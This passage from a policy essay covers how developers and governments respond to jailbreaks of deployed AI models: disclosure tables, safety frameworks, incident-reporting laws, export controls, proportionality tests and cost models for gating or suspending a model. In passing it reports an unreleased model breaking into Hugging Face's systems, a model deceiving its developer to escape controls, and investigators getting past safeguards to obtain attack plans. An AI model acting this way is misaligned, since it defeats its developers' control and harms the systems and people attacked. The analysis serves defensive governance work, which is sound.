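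OpenAI seems to have fixed this. The blog post *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) reports that by the end of April, users saw a notice when GPT-5.2 took over. OpenAI's help pages now show a message for its newer models explaining that a request needs extra safety checks and that the user can retry with a faster but possibly less capable model. This is better than a notice alone because the user can decide whether to wait. For customers' programs, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* page warns that the company may limit access while it reviews suspicious activity, and that it sometimes flags legitimate security work.

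### The case for silence

Anthropic gave the best argument for hidden safeguards while apologising for them. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes its explanation that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so the developer has to make it robust, which takes time. The developer can target a hidden safeguard much more narrowly, with very few false positives, and release the model sooner. When Anthropic made the limits visible, it warned that users might see more false positives, so hiding them had spared some innocent users a refusal.

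A similar argument supports silent patches. Attackers learn from an announcement that a gap existed, which may prompt them to look for variants while the patch is new. If the announcement comes before the patch, they can use the gap itself. Bad publicity can also lead a government or a nervous customer to overreact.

These arguments justify delay and secrecy about the technique, but they are much weaker reasons to hide that anything happened. An attacker who gets a vague, unhelpful answer will probably suspect a safeguard sooner than an honest user does, because the attacker is looking for one. A determined attacker can also compare the answer with another model's. The developer can handle probing in other ways, such as locking accounts that trigger a classifier too often. And if developers never admit to jailbreaks, customers can't tell a company that fixes them in a week from one that ignores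 them for a year.

Fear of overreaction is the hardest of these reasons for secrecy to dismiss, given what happened in June, but secrecy makes overreaction more likely. Willis hoped in 2025 that people no longer find the mere existence of software flaws surprising or alarming, because they hear about them all the time. Officials who had seen many published reports of minor jailbreaks would have been better prepared to judge the report from Amazon.

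### What a developer can publish safely

A notice doesn't have to contain anything an attacker can use. Anthropic has published detailed lists of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block and allow, and described the safety margin around them, without explaining how to get past either. A developer could sort what it knows about a jailbreak in the same way:

| Information | Who gets it | When |
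|---|---|---|
| Working prompts and the answers they produced | The developer, and other developers whose models are affected | At once, in confidence |
| What to look for in stored conversations | Business customers that keep their own records | After the patch, or sooner if someone is using the jailbreak |
| Models affected, type of harm, severity, signs of real use, dates of report and fix | The public | After the patch, or when the deadline expires |
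| Whether the patch blocks more harmless requests, and in what kind of work | All users | When the patch goes live |
| That a safeguard stepped in, and which model answered | The user who sent the request | Every time |

The third row needs some care because naming the style of prompt that worked could give an attacker much of the method, while saying only that a jailbreak affects cybersecurity requests gives away almost nothing. CERT/CC's notes from 2025 described all three methods in general terms. That was tolerable for jailbreaks CERT/CC considered minor or already mitigated, but it would be a mistake for one that unlocked help with a biological weapon. The developer should keep the method of such a jailbreak secret for as long as variants of it work, which may be as long as the model is in use.

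## Company commitments and government powers

Developers mostly decide for themselves how quickly to repair a broken safeguard and whether to restrict the model in the meantime. Safety frameworks and AI laws cover a model's release in much more detail than what happens if its safeguards fail afterwards. In June, the US government used export controls to fill this gap, although they were designed for a different problem.

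### What three developers have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for managing severe risks from their models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April, and Google was still using the framework in October, in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The table compares what the frameworks' sections on mitigation, incidents and governance provide for after a model is released.

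| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A noteworthy departure from the safeguards it has described | Anything that counts as an AI safety incident under an internal response plan | Monitoring or incidents that change its view of the risk |
| Deadline for a fix | None | None, though legal deadlines apply to reports | None |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Response teams contain the incident | An "appropriate governance function" |
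| Restricting or withdrawing the model | Free to pause, but not committed to it in most cases | Not named as a response to an incident | Not named |

Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards as it has described them or to report noteworthy deviations, generally in its next Risk Report. It publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and each must be complete only up to a cutoff date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. If a safeguard failed the day after the cutoff, the public might not read about it for seven months.

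The policy also does little about the kind of jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline. Its four capability thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, AI systems that could commit sabotage, and automated research. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic commits to classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, and to bug bounties and other ways of watching for jailbreaks. None of the thresholds covers hacking or includes an equivalent commitment for it.

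Under the policy, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must approve the Risk Report if the company goes ahead largely because other developers' models already pose similar risks. The rule applies to the company's periodic reports on overall risk, so a decision to leave one jailbreak open probably wouldn't trigger it, even though Anthropic's severity scale also compares a jailbreak with what other models offer.

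Google makes the same comparison without the extra approval. If another company's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google can count this as a reason to accept more risk from its own model. It also commits to reviewing its safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough, when incidents materially change that argument. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section thin, which is fair because the section is one paragraph long and doesn't name anyone who can order a restriction.

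OpenAI comes closest to writing down in advance what would trigger a response. When it accepts a model's risks, it records why, along with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. A universal jailbreak would be an obvious condition to include. But OpenAI's framework doesn't list the conditions or commit the company to a particular response if one occurs.

In its *Preparedness Framework*, a separate document, OpenAI makes a firmer promise not to deploy very capable models until it has built sufficient safeguards, but this also concerns the decision to release. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models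 (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). On 1 September, OpenAI still relied on the framework in *Path to Astra*, which announced the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still had a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling", but version 3.4 does not.

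Anthropic says it made the change because if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. It now commits to delaying a model only in narrow circumstances, mainly when it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that without a firm commitment Anthropic might not stay prepared to pause or restrict a model, or even consider doing so. The worry that it wouldn't consider doing so now looks too pessimistic, since in November the company held back new models without being ordered to. The worry about preparation was better founded. In June, Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off within hours but couldn't restrict it by nationality, and a commitment to restrict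 a model is of little use if the developer hasn't built the means to do it.

### The promise for the most severe jailbreaks

On 30 June, Anthropic promised to begin mitigating the most severe jailbreaks at once, such as one that somebody is using to devastate power grids or banking systems. This is the company's most specific commitment about jailbreaks, but it isn't part of its formal policy.

The weakness of this promise is that Anthropic has to act only after confirming the jailbreak's severity, which can take days, and it set no deadline for confirming it. Anthropic could have promised to start protective measures on a credible report and relax them if the jailbreak turned out to be minor. That would cause more false alarms, and after June the company understandably didn't want a single report to trigger restrictions. But if attackers might already be inside a bank's systems, a few hours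 of unnecessary restrictions are worth accepting.

The promise also doesn't specify what the preliminary mitigations are. A plan from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy's web page and describes as non-binding, gives some idea. The company would start by patching the jailbreak. If it couldn't do that immediately, it would pass difficult cases to human reviewers and change the model's instructions to reinforce the safety rules. New instructions are quick to deploy, but a jailbreak that already overrides the model's training may override them too. For a jailbreak as bad as the one in Anthropic's example, blocking all cybersecurity requests for a day would be a safer first step.

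Anthropic made no comparable promise about speed for less severe jailbreaks. It said only that it would investigate significant ones "quickly", without setting a deadline.

### What developers must report by law

Laws in Europe, California and New York require developers to report some incidents, but they mostly define these incidents by the harm done. They usually don't cover a working jailbreak that nobody has used to hurt anyone.

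| Law | Is a broken safeguard reportable if it caused no harm? | Who receives reports of qualifying incidents, and how fast | Power to order a restriction or recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Not as a serious incident, but it may require an updated risk report | The EU's AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the Code | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | No | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | None stated |
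| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Probably not | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | None stated |

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which include the leading companies' strongest models, to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to harm such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for a first report. A company has two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

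The Code also requires a developer that signs it to give the AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable, and to update the report when it has reason to think the explanation no longer holds, whether or not the model has caused harm. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons would probably require an update, while a trick for getting debugging help would not. For example, under METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the developer repeats its full risk assessment whenever the assumptions behind accepting the risk change materially. But the Code requires the developer to update its report only within a "reasonable" time, so the AI Office could learn of a serious jailbreak long after the developer does.

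California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to escape controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

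Only the last requires no injury or other harm, and it covers a model that misbehaves by itself, not one that a person has jailbroken. The bar for a catastrophic risk is also very high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If an incident puts people in imminent danger, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

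SB 53 may do more by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet this requirement, while Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document. A company whose framework promised to restrict a model within a day of confirming a severe jailbreak could in principle be penalized for taking a week, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

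New York came closer to covering jailbreaks. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, counted a critical failure of a model's technical controls as a safety incident if the failure gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A serious jailbreak could have met that test before anyone used it. The bill also prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the bill much closer to California's law. The main remaining difference is New York's shorter reporting deadline.

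Congress could override parts of these state laws. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June that a bipartisan discussion draft would create a federal framework and temporarily block certain state AI laws. If such a bill removed California's and New York's reporting duties without replacing them, developers would have even less obligation to tell US authorities about a failure.

Amazon's finding about Fable 5 would probably not have been a reportable incident under any of the three laws. This is partly reasonable, because developers receive many reports of trivial jailbreaks, and an agency that received them all would struggle to find the important ones. But a rule could require reports only above a certain severity. If developers have to report jailbreaks only after they cause harm, regulators will learn about the worst ones too late to prevent the first attack.

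### Europe's power to withdraw a model

Of the authorities in the table, only the European Commission has an explicit power to have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also start with milder measures, by requesting information, evaluating the model itself, opening a structured dialogue with the developer or asking for better safeguards. If the developer refuses a formal request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

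These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a month after Fable 5 came back. The EU's amendments to the Act that year delayed many duties for high-risk AI systems but did not change this date.

The Commission has the range of responses that the US government lacked in June, but it is doubtful that it could use them quickly. Its investigation of Grok, under a different law, had been open for ten months by early December without a decision. A serious jailbreak needs a response within days, so in an emergency the Commission would depend heavily on the developer acting voluntarily.

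### The executive order of 2 June

The US government set out a cooperative approach to advanced AI ten days before it acted against Anthropic. President Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), asked agencies to set up two arrangements that might look like ways to handle a jailbreak.

The order required the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, working with the NSA and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities, checks the findings, and helps distribute patches. If a jailbroken model found a dangerous flaw in a bank's software, the clearinghouse could help the bank fix it. But the order doesn't give the clearinghouse a role in repairing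 the model's safeguards.

The order also calls for a voluntary system, due within 60 days, for testing models before release. The NSA's director uses a classified set of tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they offer it to other trusted partners. The order sets out no procedure for a covered model whose safeguards fail after release.

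Neither arrangement was due when the government acted on 12 June. The clearinghouse's deadline was 2 July, the day after Fable 5 returned.

The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing of new AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department required a licence to provide two such models to foreigners. This probably didn't conflict with the order legally, because the licensing clause limits only what agencies can do under that section, and another clause preserves the powers they already have under other laws. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. Still, a developer that had read it as a promise of voluntary cooperation would have had good reason to feel misled.

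### Export controls on a flawed safeguard

Export controls exist to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign adversaries. They can also apply inside the United States, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign national there can count as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company, without publishing a rule first.

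The best argument for using these powers is speed. Users lost Fable 5 less than five hours after the letter arrived, and Congress didn't have to pass a new law. If officials had evidence that a foreign intelligence service was using a jailbreak to attack American hospitals, they couldn't wait months for one. The measure was also easy to reverse, and it gave the government leverage over a company that had reportedly resisted withdrawing the model.

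But a rule about foreign nationals is poorly suited to a broken safeguard. If Anthropic had been able to check every user's nationality instantly, a Canadian hospital would have lost Fable 5, but an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak, and a foreign spy could have bought access through an American reseller. The order stopped the jailbreak completely only because Anthropic couldn't carry it out as written and had to switch the model off for everyone.

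The rule makes more sense if the government's main worry was who had the models. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the bureau justified lifting the controls by citing an updated evaluation of diversion risk, the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. The best-known change to Fable 5 by then was a new classifier, which doesn't affect who can open an account. The classifier could make the model less useful to a foreign spy, and Anthropic had also promised to report malicious activity. But the government hasn't published the evaluation, so outsiders can't tell how much the classifier mattered.

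Export controls can be more precise than they were in June. The department could have exempted allied countries, required a licence only for customers linked to particular foreign militaries, or approved a list of users from the start, as it later did for Mythos 5. But these options only change who can use the model, and fixing a flawed safeguard usually starts with changing what the model will do, such as by adding a new classifier or temporarily blocking some requests. Export law gives officials no obvious way to order such changes directly. They can only withhold access until the company offers a repair they accept, which leaves the outcome to private bargaining.

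The lack of a published standard makes that bargaining worse. Before June, no developer could look up how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act, or what repair would be enough. The letter that lifted the controls let the department reimpose them but didn't settle either question for the future. A company that can't tell what will trigger a shutdown may block far more harmless requests than it needs to, or decide that reporting a jailbreak to the government is too risky.

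Export controls could still be a reasonable stopgap if a foreign military were exploiting a severe jailbreak and the developer refused to act. The government would then need to explain its evidence to the developer and replace the controls with a narrower measure within days. Based on the public evidence, the Fable 5 bypass was a poor case for export controls.

### A standing process for jailbreaks

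CNAS wants a permanent government process so that officials don't have to improvise during the next incident. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would run it with the NSA. The two agencies would meet AI developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. They would also test and rate each reported jailbreak, keep other agencies informed and authorise public disclosure.

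The government's response would then depend on the rating. The mildest option for the model itself is patching the jailbreak. Stronger options are repairing the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to users with verified identities, and cutting off public access. Officials could also protect the likely targets, which export controls do not do. For example, if a jailbreak made attacks on water companies easier, the government could help those companies secure their systems while the developer worked on a repair.

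CNAS describes this process as a way to inform the government's decisions, not to make them, which is also its main limitation. Days before Fable 5 launched, Commerce Department agencies had reportedly tested and approved it, yet the department still issued the June order. Officials who want to shut down a model for political reasons could ignore a severity rating too. A written rating would at least make ignoring it more awkward, especially if Congress could see it. To prevent this, Congress would have to pass a law allowing the strongest measures only above a certain severity, with a right of appeal.

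The choice of agencies is also open to objection. The NSA has expertise that few organisations can match, but it also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it might prefer to keep a useful jailbreak secret. It reportedly pressed for export controls on Anthropic before Fable 5 came out, so it is hard to present as a neutral judge. CAISI belongs to the department that issues export controls, so its testers could face pressure to support a decision their superiors had already made. One solution is for an outside body, such as FAR.AI or Britain's AISI, to repeat the tests and publish its own rating.

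Researchers might also dislike needing the government's permission to publish. CNAS wants jailbreaks disclosed in a way that minimises security risk but sets no time limit, so an agency could keep one secret indefinitely. A disclosure deadline like those in software security, which officials could postpone only by giving a reason, would reduce this problem.

A process this thorough could be too slow. AISI extended its jailbreak of Fable 5 to long agent tasks within days, and an attacker might be as quick. If the agencies finished every test before recommending anything, their advice could arrive after the damage was done. They would need to give a provisional rating within hours and revise it as results came in, and officials would have to be willing to relax restrictions when a rating fell.

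The government could try much of this without new legislation. Anthropic has already promised to report significant jailbreaks and to let officials test its repairs, and the June order gives the NSA a role in assessing models before release. But a voluntary process covers only the companies that take part, and xAI, whose Grok 4.5 is easy to jailbreak, might not. The process could therefore examine the most careful developers closely but miss the models that are easiest to misuse.

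## Choosing a proportionate response

A developer or government that learns of a broken safeguard has to weigh things that are hard to compare, such as a small chance of a serious cyberattack and a week of lost work for thousands of programmers. Courts face a similar problem when a government restricts people's rights for a good reason and somebody complains that the restriction goes too far. They use a test called proportionality, most of which also applies to jailbreaks.

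### The test that courts use

The UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) explains the version that Lord Reed, a judge on the UK Supreme Court, gave that year, based on a Canadian case from 1986. The court first checks that the government's aim is important enough to justify limiting a right. Preventing serious misuse of an AI model clearly is. Three questions remain:

- Does the measure work? It must have a logical connection to the aim.
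- Is there a milder measure that works as well? Strictly, the milder measure only has to avoid compromising the aim to an unacceptable degree, so it can be slightly less effective.
- Is the gain worth the cost? The court weighs the harm to the people affected against the importance of the aim, but only to the extent that the measure helps achieve it.

The last condition matters a lot for AI. To justify suspending a model over the risk of an attack on the power grid, a government has to estimate how much less likely the suspension makes such an attack, not just describe how terrible it would be.

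The second question is easy to abuse. The American judge Harry Blackmun observed that any judge with a little imagination can think of something slightly less drastic in almost any situation. Lord Reed added that this is especially true of a judge who ignores practicalities and cost. Someone who criticises an emergency decision a month later can think of milder options just as easily. A milder measure should therefore count only if the developer could have had it working in time. For example, a patch that will be ready next week is not an alternative to blocking dangerous requests today.

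*Proportionality Balancing*, an article in the Columbia Journal of Transnational Law, describes a first step in which the judge confirms that the government has the constitutional authority to take the measure. In June, lawyers disagreed about whether export-control law covered the Fable 5 order, so the order might have failed this step.

### A ban on one bank

In October 2009 the British Treasury ordered every firm in the financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. In *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), five of the nine UK Supreme Court judges found the order disproportionate. They reasoned that the risk was inherent in banking and that comparable banks posed just as much of it, so singling out one was arbitrary. The other four thought the Treasury deserved wide latitude and had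 good reasons for not including every Iranian bank. Lord Reed was one of the four, although the whole court accepted his statement of the proportionality test. People who apply the same test argue about the same questions, but they can still reach different answers.

Six of the judges also held that the Treasury should have let the bank respond before the order took effect. They allowed exceptions where consultation would be impractical or would defeat the order's purpose, but neither exception applied. The bank could rearrange its affairs just as easily after the order as before it.

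British case law doesn't bind the US government, let alone a private developer, but both parts of the decision are useful. The first suggests checking whether other models pose the same risk. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes how investigators from the US Government Accountability Office bypassed the safeguards on four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive. If the four sets of plans were equally useful, suspending only one of the models would have protected hardly anyone. But the plans may have differed, since one model can produce a workable plan where another produces a vague one.

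The second part of the decision supports talking to the developer first. A bank suspected of helping a weapons programme might use a warning to hide something, but a developer whose model has a jailbreak is not usually the one misusing it, so consulting the developer for a few hours would rarely help an attacker.

### How each response fares

Banning an identified attacker passes the test most easily, because other users lose nothing. Wider restrictions, such as identity checks, do worse on the third question because they also burden honest people.

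Leaving a minor jailbreak open and watching it also passes, because a stronger measure would have hardly any harm to prevent.

A patch keeps the model available, but its false positives continue long after the emergency. A patch that wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of requests for a year turns away as many requests as a suspension of nearly two days. Users lose less if a fallback model answers the blocked requests. But the patch doesn't stop attackers if the fallback model can give them the same help, as Opus 4.8 apparently could in June.

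Gating is hard to justify on the second question, because one can nearly always think of a narrower block. The developer should look for one as soon as it has time, but a broad block may be the only kind it can trust in the first few hours.

Suspending a model stops people from jailbreaking it but may not prevent the harm, because attackers may have other models. Suspension should also be compared with gating. If gating would prevent nine-tenths of the harm, the extra disruption of suspension is justified only if preventing the remaining tenth is worth it.

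### A simple cost model

A short formula makes these comparisons more concrete:

Expected cost = days × (serious attempts per day × share not blocked × added chance of success × harm per success + daily disruption)

The "added chance of success" is the capability gain expressed as a probability, so it is zero if a cheap, public model can do the same job.

The figures in this example are invented. A developer needs seven days to build a patch, and attackers make two serious attempts a day. Leaving the model up in the meantime blocks no attempts and causes no disruption. Gating blocks 90% of attempts and costs $2 million a day in disruption. Suspension blocks every attempt and costs $20 million a day.

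| Added chance of success | Harm per success | Leave up while patching | Gate | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $10 million | **$0.14 million** | $14 million | $140 million |
| 0.01 | $1 billion | $140 million | **$28 million** | $140 million |
| 0.001 | $100 billion | $1,400 million | $154 million | **$140 million** |

In the middle row, two attempts a day, each with a 1% chance of doing $1 billion in harm, come to $20 million a day in expected harm, or $140 million over the week. Gating lets through a tenth of that harm and adds $2 million a day in disruption, for a total of $4 million a day.

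Suspension is only narrowly the best choice in the bottom row. If gating blocked 95% of attempts instead of 90%, it would cost $84 million and be the best choice again. When the possible harm is enormous, the right response can depend on fairly small differences in how well gating works.

The three cases differ in how much harm attackers would do each day, on average, if nobody stopped them. With these costs, gating is the best response when that harm is between about $2.2 million and $180 million a day. Below that range, it is better to leave the model up, and above it, to suspend the model. A developer that hasn't built a way to gate the relevant requests can only leave the model up or suspend it, and should suspend it once the harm reaches $20 million a day. Building the gate in advance would spare its customers many of those suspensions.

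The model leaves out a great deal:

- It holds the number of attempts constant, although a jailbreak that spreads on social media could bring hundreds a day.
- It charges the same for every day of disruption. An hour offline barely matters, while a month can drive customers away for good.
- It stops after seven days, so it ignores the false positives of the eventual patch.
- It counts the work of security teams who lose the model only if somebody remembers to include it, and that loss can itself make attacks easier.
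- It treats a dollar lost by the developer like a dollar lost by the victim of an attack.

The largest problem is that nobody knows the added chance of success to within a factor of ten. The formula is therefore most useful for finding which uncertain number would change the decision. In the bottom row, one such number is the share of attempts that gating blocks, which testers can measure much more easily than the harm a catastrophe would cause.

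### Turning attacker effort into a deadline

The cost model treats a safeguard as a filter that stops a fixed share of attempts. In reality, someone who keeps trying often gets through eventually, so much of what a safeguard does is waste the attacker's time. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, base a risk estimate on that lost time. They imagine a developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm, and show how it could argue that its safeguards keep the risk below a chosen threshold. The method has five steps:

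1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what a person planning the harm would ask. Testers try to get them answered, and the developer records how many each tester gets through over time.
2. The developer adds time for banned accounts. Testers keep their accounts, but whenever the system would have banned them, their recorded time goes up by roughly what it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. A separate team measures that.
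3. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they are willing to keep trying, how much damage a success would do, and how the chance of success grows with time. They estimate this last figure both for people with no AI model and for people with an unprotected one.
4. The developer adjusts for the time lost to safeguards. Suppose a novice with an unprotected model needs 100 days to reach a 5% chance of success, and getting around the safeguards takes another 60. The novice now reaches 5% on day 160, and anyone who gives up earlier never gets there.
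5. The developer calculates the average chance of success across all these people, with the protected model and with no model.

The risk that the model adds in a year is then:

Added risk = attempts per year × damage per success × (average chance with the protected model − average chance with no model)

This also gives a time limit for responding. Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. The risk rises with a delay because people partway through an attempt still need time to finish, and in their example it takes three months to cross the threshold. Their imaginary developer would act in time, because it promises to correct the problem within one month of identifying it, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

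However, the three months begin when the jailbreak appears, while the one month begins when the developer realises that the risk is rising. To stay below the threshold, the developer has to notice within about two months. A company that discovers the jailbreak in its logs after ten weeks no longer has enough time for the repair.

Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary, and the three months come from example settings, so neither number is a recommendation. They expect real developers to respond as fast as is feasible, and suggest running drills before release.

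Like rapid patching, the method suits slow harms better than fast ones. It covers novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt, and the paper leaves faster harms as an open problem. A hacker who gets working attack code may use it the same day. So a jailbreak that helps with ransomware can need a faster response than one that helps with a biological weapon, even though the weapon would do far more harm.

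The simulation also assumes that publishing a jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which is optimistic, and the estimates are very uncertain. A developer can choose a cautious value for each one, but Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations amount to "crying wolf". *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary from Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped write the paper, presents the method as one option among several. Its most practical idea is for the developer to keep testing after release, for example through a bug bounty, to detect rising risk before it crosses the threshold.

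### Acting before the facts are in

In the first hours after a report, the developer may not know whether the jailbreak works on other requests or whether anyone is using it. European law has rules for acting under this kind of uncertainty, mainly in health and environmental policy. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, officials may act when a scientific evaluation has identified a possible danger but can't determine the risk with enough certainty. Their measures must be proportionate, treat similar cases alike, and take account of the drawbacks of both action and inaction. Officials must review the measures as evidence arrives.

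These rules give more guidance on how to act than on when to act. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) found that most experts don't think the precautionary principle calls for specific measures such as bans, but that they disagree about how to decide when precaution is justified.

The European Commission said in a press release that precautionary measures may last as long as the evidence remains incomplete and the risk seems too high. That would be a dangerous rule for AI models, because the evidence about a model's safeguards is always incomplete. A pause should instead end automatically, say after 24 hours, unless someone can point to a test result that justifies another day.

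The Commission also says officials may make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence. For a jailbreak, this should usually be the developer, which is best placed to find that evidence. But a developer can't investigate a jailbreak it hasn't seen, so whoever demands a restriction should give it the prompts.

Stopping quickly is easier than starting again. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly, which paused Covid-19 trials after participants fell ill, before anyone knew whether the treatment was responsible. In such cases, an independent board investigates and regulators then review its recommendation. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. A developer that wants short pauses should decide in advance who can end them and what evidence that person needs.

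#### Thresholds set in advance

O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering answers, and a high one for shutdown. In one of their examples, a company has clear evidence that someone is using its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company calls an emergency meeting, then limits the model to customers whose work is critical to safety and gives everyone else the previous generation until it has fixed the problem.

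Some responses have to be automatic because a person would be too slow. People also need the power to act when no threshold has been crossed, since nobody can predict every kind of failure. O'Brien and colleagues mention Toyota's production line, which any worker can stop by pulling a cord. An AI company could let the analyst on the night shift block a category of requests until morning, while reserving suspension for senior staff.

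The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI developers on safety, found that their frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and don't always make clear who makes decisions.

#### What a day of testing is worth

The cost model can also estimate whether it is worth waiting a day for test results. Suppose a new report has a 10% chance of describing the catastrophic jailbreak in the bottom row of the table and a 90% chance of describing the trivial one in the top row. A perfect test takes one day. Afterwards, the developer suspends the model for six days if the jailbreak is catastrophic, and leaves it up if it is trivial. The expected costs over the week, again with invented figures, are:

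| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Gate for a day while testing, then decide | $16 million |
| Gate for the whole week without testing | $28 million |
| Leave the model up for a day while testing, then decide | $32 million |
| Suspend for a day while testing, then decide | $32 million |

The day of testing saves about $12 million, but only if the developer gates the model during that day. Testing while the jailbreak stays open is worse than gating the model for the week without testing, because there is a small chance that the first day goes very badly.

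The test also has to be reliable. If it mistakes one in five catastrophic jailbreaks for trivial ones, and the developer trusts the result, the expected cost of the first plan rises to about $38 million. With these figures, the test is worth running only if it misses fewer than about one in nine catastrophic jailbreaks. A developer with a less reliable test should keep the gate in place after a reassuring first result and test again.

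### From severity level to first response

CNAS argues that higher risk calls for a stronger and faster response, but it doesn't assign a response to each level of severity. The following table assigns responses to the levels of Anthropic's draft severity scale. It is a synthesis of the evidence on each kind of response, not a published standard. It treats real use separately because the scale doesn't score it.

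| Severity | First response if nobody seems to be using it | First response if someone is | First review |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 (none) | Leave it open and record why | Ban accounts that cause harm | When other tools or the model change |
| CJS-1 (low) | Monitor it, and fix it in the next routine update | Ban the accounts and start a patch | Within a month |
| CJS-2 (medium) | Start a patch immediately | Also gate the affected requests for unverified users | Within a week |
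| CJS-3 (high) | Gate the affected requests the same day, except for users already vetted | Also warn likely targets and ban the accounts | After 24 hours |
| CJS-4 (critical) | Gate the whole subject within hours, and suspend the model if tests show that too much gets through | Suspend at once unless gating demonstrably stops the attack, and warn likely targets | Every 24 hours |

Before anyone has confirmed the severity, the developer can respond at the highest level that credible evidence supports, and move down as results come in. An unconfirmed report should justify at most a day of gating, unless there are signs of an attack in progress. Otherwise anyone could take a model offline by making an alarming claim. Under these rules, officials who feared the worst about Fable 5 would have started by asking Anthropic to block the affected requests for a day.

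The levels cover only cybersecurity. In other fields, the choice of response should also depend on how quickly the harm could happen and whether it could be reversed. If a single jailbroken answer could cause serious harm, the jailbreak calls for the response for the next level up, because a patch would come too late.

### When the worst case is a catastrophe

A properly calculated average gives some weight to extreme outcomes, which answers the objection that averages are useless when one outcome is catastrophic. A single best guess, however, can be badly misleading. In the bottom row of the cost example, the added chance of success was 0.001. Suppose the true figure is equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001 or 0.01. The average is then 0.0037, which raises the expected cost of gating from $154 million to $532 million, while the cost of suspension stays at $140 million. Suspension is now clearly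 better, although the two responses looked almost equally good under the best guess.

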